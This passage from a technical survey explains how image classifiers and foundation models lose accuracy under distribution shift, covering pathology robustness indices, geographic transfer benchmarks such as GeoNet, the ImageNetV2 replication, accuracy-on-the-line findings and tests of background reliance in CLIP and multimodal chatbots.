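Two studies in 2026 raised the index by fine-tuning existing foundation models. In July, Filiot and colleagues, most of them at the company Waiv, reported that their method raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. After fine-tuning, its embeddings of Camelyon tiles clustered by tissue rather than by hospital, even though the fine-tuning used no data from those five hospitals. The models also did better on average in three other sets of benchmarks, whose tasks include predicting gene activity, mutations and survival from tissue images.

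The July paper did not explain the method. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fully described a similar one, called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset of matching tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitized on seven scanners. Training moves embeddings of the same location under two combinations of stain and scanner closer together, and embeddings of different locations further apart. SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index for all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366.

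That gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. The improvement in other tests is more independent evidence. On 38 classification tasks, for example, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model. But four of the seven models became worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct. Accuracy on one dataset of many cancer types also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The experiments can't show whether the models lost a shortcut that worked on that dataset or useful information about the tissue.

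### Failures hidden by the average

A model can have a high PathoROB index even if the hospital still dominates for many tiles. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, July 2026) found that the index also leaves many tiles out. On Camelyon, the index uses only each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, and most of these share both its tissue class and its hospital, so they don't count towards the score. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of tiles had any neighbour that did count.

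Their alternative gives every tile its own score. It takes the average distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue class from another hospital, and the average distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest with another tissue class from the same hospital. The margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

A tile with $d_{SO} = 0.2$ and $d_{OS} = 0.3$ has a margin of 0.2. A negative margin means the tile is closer to tiles of a different tissue from its own hospital than to tiles of the same tissue from other hospitals.

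| Model | PathoROB index on Camelyon | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the hospital dominates for nearly twice as many tiles with CONCH. For all 20 models, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin on each of the study's three datasets. If those tiles came mainly from one type of tumour or one group of patients, a model with a good average could still be unsafe for them. Grisi and colleagues raise this possibility but have not yet tested it.

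### Does a higher index mean better diagnosis?

Researchers have not shown that raising the PathoROB index makes diagnosis more accurate at new hospitals. The closest evidence is from Grisi and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on embeddings from the 20 models. They gradually strengthened the correlation between tissue class and hospital in the training tiles, keeping the total number of tiles and the proportions of each class and hospital fixed. They then tested the classifiers on hospitals absent from training. Models with a higher index tended to lose less accuracy as the correlation grew, with rank correlations of 0.65, 0.84 and 0.84 on the three datasets.

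This supports using the index to predict which models are vulnerable to a misleading link. However, the experiment measured how much performance each model lost from its own starting point, so a model that lost little could still be less accurate at a new hospital than one that lost more. The models also classified single tiles, whereas a diagnosis concerns a patient. Grisi and colleagues say that their margin does not replace testing at outside hospitals, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the PathoROB index does not directly measure how well a model performs a specific task after a shift. The SPECTRA paper likewise describes its evidence as "not diagnostic accuracy".

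A model can also rank high on de Jong and colleagues' index and low on a related task. Ebbert and Della Corte trained classifiers to grade prostate cancer on eight slides and tested them on a ninth, repeating this for each slide. Virchow2, the only model that scored above 1 on the index, tied for the lowest accuracy of seven models, at 47.2%. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the highest, at 59.7%, even though the source slide was easiest to identify from its embeddings. With only nine slides, all from one hospital, the study can't establish how the models would rank at new hospitals, but it suggests that training on the relevant tissue can matter more than suppressing differences between slides.

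*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested how well seven AI models diagnosed soft-tissue tumours in controlled experiments that varied the stains and scanners. Several foundation models, including Virchow and a version of UNI, showed encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

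## How much accuracy is lost between countries and between repeated collections?

Both objects and their surroundings can differ between countries. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) measures how well classifiers transfer between photographs from the United States and photographs from Asia. One of its datasets tests how well classifiers recognize scenes, such as kitchens and railway stations, and another tests how well they recognize objects.

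The scene dataset has 205 categories and draws on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs labelled by people. Looking up the GPS locations of the collection's Flickr photographs gave about 190,000 American images but only 27,000 Asian ones. The Asian images were kept for testing, and a separate Asian training set came from searching Flickr for photographs from Asia whose tags matched exactly one category, in English or any of six other languages. The Asian training labels therefore come from tags, which are less reliable than the human labels on the American images.

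The object dataset has 600 categories, each with at least 20 images from both regions. The images come from WebVision, which other researchers gathered with web searches. Kalluri and colleagues checked the test images by hand and removed training images that nearly duplicated them.

### Context, design and label frequencies

Kalluri and colleagues treat each image as a foreground $f$ and a background $b$, and split the joint distribution of images and labels into three factors:

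$$p(x, y) = \underbrace{p(b|y)}_{\text{context}}\; \underbrace{p(f|y)}_{\text{design}}\; \underbrace{p(y)}_{\text{prior}}$$

Context is the distribution of backgrounds for each label, like $p(z|y)$ in the two-site example. Design is how the objects themselves look. Castles and candles, for instance, look different in the two regions. The prior is how common each label is. For example, baseball stadiums are more common in the American images and monasteries in the Asian ones.

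The chain rule gives $p(f|b, y)$ as the middle factor. Replacing it with $p(f|y)$ assumes that, once the label is known, the background carries no information about what the object looks like. The assumption can fail when a dataset pools several places. Suppose half of a dataset's candle photographs come from a country where candles are red and stand in temples, and half from a country where they are white and stand on dining tables. Half the candles are red and half the backgrounds are dining tables, so the assumption implies that a quarter of the photographs show red candles on dining tables, but none do. GeoNet's Asian images come mostly from Japan, India, Korea, China and Taiwan, so the assumption probably fails for those images too.

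Separating foreground from background is also awkward for scenes, because the background often helps define the label. In a living room, the researchers count the sofa and table as foreground and the floor and walls as background. They acknowledge that context may help classifiers recognise scenes, so a classifier that ignored it could do worse in both regions.

### Transfer between the United States and Asia

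The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on images from one region and tested them on both. (The two American scores of 56.35% are identical in the paper.)

| Task and training region | Accuracy on American images | Accuracy on Asian images |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, trained on the US | 56.35% | 36.27% |
| Scenes, trained on Asia | 21.03% | 49.63% |
| Objects, trained on the US | 56.35% | 36.98% |
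| Objects, trained on Asia | 40.43% | 60.37% |

The American-trained networks lost 20.08 points of accuracy on scenes and 19.37 on objects when tested on images from Asia. Part of that loss may be because the Asian images are harder to classify, but even on the same Asian images, the American-trained network scored 13 points lower than the Asian-trained one for scenes and 23 points lower for objects. The 13-point gap for scenes is probably too small, because the Asian-trained network was trained on unreliable tags. On 8,358 scenes from Africa, the American-trained network scored 32.20%.

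Kalluri and colleagues made a balanced version of each dataset, with about 200 to 300 images per category, to find out how much of the loss came from differences in label frequencies.

| | American images | Asian images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.08 points |
| Scenes, balanced | 55.52% | 42.6% | 12.92 points |
| Objects, original | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.37 points |
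| Objects, balanced | 52.72% | 37.3% | 15.42 points |

Balancing removed about a third of the gap for scenes and a fifth for objects, so label frequencies seem to explain only part of the loss. Even the fifth for objects is doubtful, because the gap narrowed mainly through a fall in accuracy in the United States, while accuracy in Asia barely rose. Balancing also required dropping about a quarter of the categories because they had too few images, which changed the task.

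The remaining loss is harder to divide between context and design. Accuracy fell substantially for animals, which look much the same in both regions but live in different habitats. It also fell for equipment and household objects, whose designs differ, and it fell least for food, such as bottled water and ice cream. This pattern suggests that both factors matter, but the researchers judged, rather than measured, which kind of change affected each group. Individual errors also suggest that both matter. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction highlighted the background when one network labelled a kitchen an art studio. In another case, they correctly highlighted an oil lamp, but the network labelled it a bouquet.

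### Adapting with unlabelled images

Kalluri and colleagues then tried eight domain adaptation methods, using labelled images from one region and unlabelled images from the other. All eight scored below a network with no adaptation, for both tasks and in both directions. When networks trained on American images were tested on Asian scenes, they scored between 29.58% and 34.68% with adaptation and 36.27% without it. The same methods had done well on DomainNet, where images differ in style, such as photographs, sketches and paintings.

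Several methods train a network to produce similar features for both regions. If some labels are more common in one region than the other, this may match the features of baseball stadiums in one region with those of monasteries in the other. Methods designed for changed pairings of labels and backgrounds try to avoid this.

Adaptation did better in *Tell, Don't Show!* (2024), which used a newer architecture, a vision transformer. Averaged over the two tasks and two directions, accuracy was 46.53% without adaptation, and five of six methods improved on it, by up to 3.7 points. But only one of the six raised accuracy on scenes when transferring from the United States to Asia, by 1.3 points.

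The paper's own method, LaGTran, gained much more by using the text that accompanies web photographs:

1. Train a text classifier on captions and tags from the labelled region.
2. Use it to guess labels for the other region's photographs from their captions and tags.
3. Train an image classifier on both sets of photographs. The finished classifier needs no text.

LaGTran averaged 60.24%, about 14 points above no adaptation. Part of this gain may come from how GeoNet was built. The Asian scene photographs are in the training set because their tags matched a category, so the text can be nearly enough to identify the label. However, the gain was even larger in the other direction, from 36.85% to 57.02%, and the American scenes were not chosen by their tags.

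### Large and small losses

In GeoNet, the country, the photographers and the label frequencies change together. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced StreetView StoreFronts, which varies the country, year and camera one at a time. The task is to classify shopfronts in Google Street View images into 20 types of business. The training set has 200,000 images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, taken in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test set has 10,000 images.

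Koh and colleagues tested a shift over a shorter distance, from New York to California. They trained a network on 53,277 New York driving images to answer nine yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contains a bus, a pedestrian or a traffic light.

| Change | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Shopfronts: North America to France | 72.8% | 43.3% |
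| Shopfronts: 2019 to 2018 | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Shopfronts: 2019 to 2017 | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Shopfronts: new camera to old camera | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Driving: New York to California | 87.9% | 86.9% |

One explanation is that accuracy falls when the relevant parts of the image look different. The shopfront researchers noticed that French buildings and shop designs differed from North American ones, but they found no obvious visual sign of the year or the camera. Cars and traffic lights probably also look much the same in New York and California. Altering the training images to make them more varied hardly helped with the French shopfronts. The best method had an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary training.

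The French result needs some caution. No network trained on French shopfronts was tested on the same images, so French shopfronts might simply be harder to classify. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, says the team could not release the data publicly, which makes it difficult for others to run that comparison.

The task may also partly explain the small loss in California. If only 10% of images contained a bus, a network that never detected one would be right 90% of the time on that question. Averaging accuracy over nine such questions can hide large losses on rare objects. Koh and colleagues concluded that harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object, would be better tests of driving systems.

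Distance alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier loses on satellite images. A network learned to recognise 62 types of building and land use from images taken before 2013 in five world regions. On other images from the same years, its accuracy was 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa but was at least 55% in every other region. Few training images came from either Africa or Oceania, yet accuracy on the later images was 59.1% in Oceania, so a shortage of training data does not by itself explain the low accuracy in Africa.

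The researchers replaced half the training images with more recent ones to check whether the later images were just harder. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on the same test images, so the shift caused much of the loss. They suggest Africa's infrastructure may be more distinctive and may have changed more over the period. Africa also had a different mix of labels, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

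The meaning of some visual clues may even reverse between countries. Koh and colleagues note that a metal roof rather than a thatched one indicates a wealthier household in Kenya and Uganda but could indicate a poorer one elsewhere. A model that relied on roofs would then make the same kind of error as the classifier from site A does at site B.

### Newer models

The web images used to pretrain models come from many countries, but not equally. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used captions to locate images of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three widely used training datasets, and found large differences in how well each part of the world was represented.

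*Tell, Don't Show!* tested CLIP on GeoNet without training it on either region. CLIP scored 54.34% on American scenes and 43.41% on Asian ones, a gap of 11 points. For objects, it scored 53.83% on American images and 49.84% on Asian ones, a gap of 4 points. The ResNet-50 trained on American images had a gap of 19 points for objects. This suggests that most of the ResNet's loss on objects came from its American training data rather than from harder Asian images. CLIP's larger gap for scenes could come from harder images or from its own training data.

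More recent tests also show large differences between countries, but they measure abilities other than object recognition. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which tests knowledge of everyday culture, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95.26% of image questions correctly for China and 67.38% for Algeria. *TimeSpot* (2026) asked models to work out where and when a photograph was taken. Many were almost perfect for Ireland, Switzerland and the Netherlands, while OpenAI's o4-mini was almost perfect for some countries and failed completely for others. A model may recognise a mailbox in Algeria without knowing Algerian customs or being able to name the country, so these scores are only indirect evidence about object recognition.

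### Collecting ImageNet again

Accuracy can also fall when researchers try to repeat a dataset's original collection process. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet. They took 10,000 images from Flickr, the original source, using similar search terms and upload dates, and had paid online workers check the labels, as the original team had done. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best one falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

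Chance could account for only about one point of the lost accuracy. Better models lost slightly less than weaker ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If a decade of tuning had fitted classifiers to the particular images in the old test set, we would expect later models to lose more, because their developers had had more chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

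"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three test sets chosen from the same pool of candidate images using selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its class. Wrongly labelled images were removed from each set. By the selection formula, choosing images this way changes which pictures of each class remain.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
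|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of ImageNet images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule for selecting images changed accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy on the matched images was almost 12 points lower than on the original ImageNet images, even though they were matched to the originals' average selection frequency of 71% and so should have been about as easy.

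Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching failed because each selection frequency was a noisy estimate from about ten workers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 50% would pick an unclear one. Clear images make up 90% of ImageNet, which has already been filtered, but only 30% of the new pool. By Bayes' rule, among images that exactly eight of ten workers picked, 98% of those from ImageNet are clear, compared with 65% of those from the pool. The measured frequency is 80% for both groups, but the true frequencies average 89% for ImageNet and 76% for the pool.

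More workers would reduce this error. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with $n$ workers per image produces a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the true selection frequency, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of its distribution in the pool. If both equal 2, the pool's share of the mixture is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

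The researchers then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were less recognisable. The frequencies were higher overall than before, probably because the researchers screened workers more strictly, but this should not affect the comparison much because both sets of images appeared in the same tasks. The original data also supported the explanation, since the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

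Finally, they estimated what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Using the new measurements directly reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to an estimated 5.7. A statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The last figure depends on that model's assumptions, but even by the simpler estimate, the mismatch in frequencies accounts for about half the loss.

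This supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new images were harder, but it weakens their argument that models had not overfit to the old test set. After the correction, better models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than worse ones. Overfitting could therefore explain some of the remaining 3.6-point drop, as could differences between workers or changes over time in what they accept as a good example of a class.

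## Do higher test scores or larger pretrained models solve the problem?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives good evidence that models with better ordinary test scores also tend to do better at new sites. Across more than 3,000 trained models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually rose together, often so regularly that one could be predicted from the other. If this pattern always held, developers could worry less about distribution shift and simply keep improving ordinary test scores.

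### Accuracy on the line

For each pair of source and target datasets, Miller and colleagues trained many models on the source, varying the architecture, training time and number of images. They tested every model on held-out source images and on the target, then plotted one point per model. They first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out the high accuracies. On this scale, the points often lay close to a straight line:

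$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) + b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on the source would have 69% on the target, and one with 97.7% would have 93%. Every model loses accuracy, but a model that is better on the source is still better on the target.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled target accuracy that the line accounts for.

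| Source and target | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, seen and unseen cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, seen and unseen cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

A high $R^2$ doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose. For the satellite images, the score is accuracy in the worst region. The line fits these scores almost perfectly, even though the network discussed earlier scored only 32.3%. Training for longer or on more satellite images moved models along the line rather than above it.

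The trend was much weaker on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from five hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this spread, but strongly altering the training images reduced it. For iWildCam, the fit was also less regular when the researchers split the source images into training and test sets differently.

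Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Images of two classes form two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. In the target, the centre $\mu$ moves to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. They prove that for any linear classifier trained only on the source, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

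$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the random part of the shift hardly affects the classifier. But the move from site A to site B reverses a feature that the classifier has learned to use. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and Miller and colleagues note that a shift chosen with knowledge of the models can break the trend.

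### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful change?

The two-site example shows how the trend can appear even when models use a spurious correlation. The classifier that follows the ground beats the animal-only classifier at site A and at any target with a match rate above 80%. So a benchmark with a match rate of 85% would make relying on the background look like a good strategy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many widely used benchmarks have this defect. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), the group states that a test is useful only if correlations that do not come from the cause of the label either reverse in the target or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the two-site example, "sufficiently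 weak" means a match rate below 80%. When this condition holds, source and target accuracy should no longer have a strong positive relationship, so Salaudeen and colleagues treat such a relationship as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could score well on a benchmark where most patients with the condition have a tube, but miss the patients who still need treatment.

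Salaudeen and colleagues checked image datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and most showed accuracy on the line. The ICLR 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also lists a few well-specified datasets and suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations abruptly. Camelyon17 is a plausible candidate for a well-specified dataset, given the weak trend that Miller and colleagues found. But a weak trend alone doesn't show that a benchmark tests spurious correlations, because random differences between training runs can also scatter the points.

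Accuracy at two sites can rise together across models even when the shift is harmful, depending on which models researchers compare. Suppose every classifier uses the ground to label a random half of the images and the animal to label the other half. The ground gives the right label 90% of the time at site A and 10% at site B. If a classifier uses the animal's features to get the right label 70% of the time at both sites, its overall accuracy is 80% at site A and 40% at site B. If a better classifier does so 90% of the time, its accuracy is 90% and 50%. The trend is positive, yet both classifiers lose 40 points because of the background. The trend reverses only if some models rely on the background less than others do.

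### Images on which better models do worse

A positive trend over a whole target dataset can also hide images on which the trend is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train many models on the source, and measure each one's source accuracy.
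2. Record which target images each model labels correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, then search for the subset of that size with the lowest correlation between the models' source accuracy and their accuracy on the subset.

There are too many subsets to try each one, so the method gives every image a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights gradually to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps the sum of the weights near the chosen subset size.

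The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. PACS tests models on sketches after training them on photographs, paintings and cartoons. VLCS combines four collections of object photographs.

| Target | Images in target | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
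| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Beery and colleagues' camera traps, one new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 in the subset. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 over all the images and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000. OODSelect left out camera-trap images such as those of centred bobcats in daylight, which resembled the training data, and selected images such as those of partly hidden bobcats and those taken in infrared.

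Searching for a negative correlation could produce one by chance, so the researchers used one set of models to choose the images and a separate set to measure the correlation. The negative correlation weakened but persisted when the two sets contained different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive trend. The images that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting difficult images. Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, overlapped more than chance would predict.

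These checks make it unlikely that the negative trends come from quirks of individual models, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers did not hold out images as they did models, so the correlation describes the chosen images and might not appear in a fresh sample from the same hospital. Wrong labels could also explain the trends. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a model that correctly recognises a healthy chest is marked wrong, so better models could score lower on such images. The check on the most misclassified images would not rule this out, because weaker models may be marked correct on many of the mislabelled images.

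The size of a subset can also overstate how many images a spurious correlation affects. Suppose every model gets 900 of a subset's 1,000 images right, and better models do worse on the other 100. The trend over all 1,000 is negative, though only a tenth of the images cause it. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients that a spurious correlation harms.

Patient records provide some independent evidence that the X-ray subset is distinctive. In the subset, 68% of images had a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, and the two also differed in patients' sex, race and medical devices. The other image datasets lack such records, so the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

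Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's target error under certain conditions and demonstrated the effect on artificial and real datasets. A likely reason is that a model can only fit a wrong label by using details unrelated to the true one, as when it memorizes exceptions. Using those details may do little harm on the source but cause errors on data where the details change. Larger datasets did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse, perhaps because at the same error rate they contain more wrong labels to fit.

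### Typical and unusual backgrounds

Models pretrained on huge collections of web images are exposed to many more combinations of objects and backgrounds than a model trained at one site. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy in iWildCam at both the cameras used for training and new ones. It also changed the linear relationship between the two accuracies, but it did not change that relationship for satellite images. Large differences between sites remain after pretraining for BioCLIP 2 on camera-trap images and for many pathology models.

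OODSelect's results for vision-language models such as CLIP are ambiguous. Models that did better on the source data without further training on it also did better on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the source may have been as new to these models as the target, or both may have been in their pretraining data.

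CounterAnimal is a more direct test. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. One part shows the animals in typical habitats and the other on unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that can also take an outline of the object as input. Without an outline, it scored 79.0% on typical backgrounds and 62.0% on unusual ones.

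If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should make the two parts equally easy. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the animals, then replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the animals. The gap for ordinary CLIP fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They concluded that the photographs with unusual backgrounds may be harder for other reasons, which might account for 8 to 10 points of the gap.

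Giving AlphaCLIP the animal's outline narrowed the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test of the background's effect, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole image and can use the surroundings. Even the grey-background test only roughly separates the background's effect from other causes, because enlarging the animal may help more in one part of the dataset than in the other, and the program may outline animals less accurately on some backgrounds.

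In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined CLIP's errors individually. They grouped similar patches of each photograph, hid one group at a time, and measured how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakened. If the patches that mattered most lay mainly in the background, they counted the error as background-driven.

The version of CLIP they tested misclassified 32.1% of photographs with typical backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, respectively, were background-driven. Multiplying these rates gives background-driven errors on about 2.0% of the typical photographs and 3.4% of the unusual ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

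That estimate is probably too low. A background can decide between two similar animals even when the model relies mostly on the animal, as the snow at site A does when a blurred animal could be either species. Agarwal and colleagues would count such an error as a confusion between animals. The background's contribution could lie anywhere between their estimate and the 6.5 points that the grey background removed, but neither method supports attributing the whole gap to it. Agarwal and colleagues also say that CounterAnimal was split according to CLIP's own accuracy, which would tend to put photographs that are hard for CLIP for any reason into the harder part.

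### Do larger models rely on the background less?

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens. They then made 11 altered versions of each of the 33,000 resulting images, for example by changing the object's size or flipping the image, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

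The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP by an average of 24 points compared with the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Editing the images can also distort the objects, which may explain some of the drop.

The table shows five of the 18 models tested, including three trained on the same collection of web images, LAION-2B. The columns for background-driven errors give each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

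| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, object resized | Background-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 7.3% of images | 22.1% | 29.8% of images |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L | 59.7% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 24.8% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-H | 60.2% | 6.5% | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H at high resolution | 65.2% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 18.5% |

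Among the three LAION models, size made almost no difference to background-driven errors on the new backgrounds, and larger models made slightly fewer when the object's size changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models still rely substantially on the background, but they base this on the background's share of each model's errors, which can stay high even as the total number of errors falls. Per image, the best model made about a quarter fewer background-driven errors than the smallest one on the new backgrounds, and over a third fewer with resized objects. The best model also differs in training data and resolution, so size may not be the reason.

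Other features of a model can matter more than its size. A transformer cuts an image into square patches before processing it. In a comparison of two models with the same training data, the background drove 50.7% of errors on resized objects for the model with patches 32 pixels wide, and 30.5% for the one with 16-pixel patches. Larger patches preserve less detail of a small object, so the background becomes the clearer clue.

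*From What to How* (2025) reports somewhat more favourable results for larger models. It measured how well CLIP models separate images of a class from distractors that share only a spurious feature with it. Larger models consistently did better, and CLIP was more robust to spurious features than simple linear classifiers were. The study still found more than 220 cases of failure, some of which came from ambiguous words such as "crane" or from text in the image rather than from a spurious visual feature.

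### Models that answer questions about images

Chatbots that accept images don't choose from a fixed list of labels, but their answers can still depend on misleading clues. A model might see an umbrella and answer that it is raining, although the picture shows sunshine. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark of such cases by starting with the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

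1. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong.
2. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and people accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, an image generator produced ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
4. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

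Fifteen models were tested on the original images, the generated images with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Original images | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
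| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |

On the original images, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o was bound to score low because the researchers chose the images from its mistakes. Other models may score low partly because they make similar mistakes, and partly because questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard. The results for o3 and o4-mini on the generated pictures are more informative, since the researchers used neither model to select the cases. Both scored about 50%, over 30 points below their accuracy on ordinary questions. But the ordinary questions differ from these cases in more than the misleading feature, so the drop doesn't measure that feature's effect alone.

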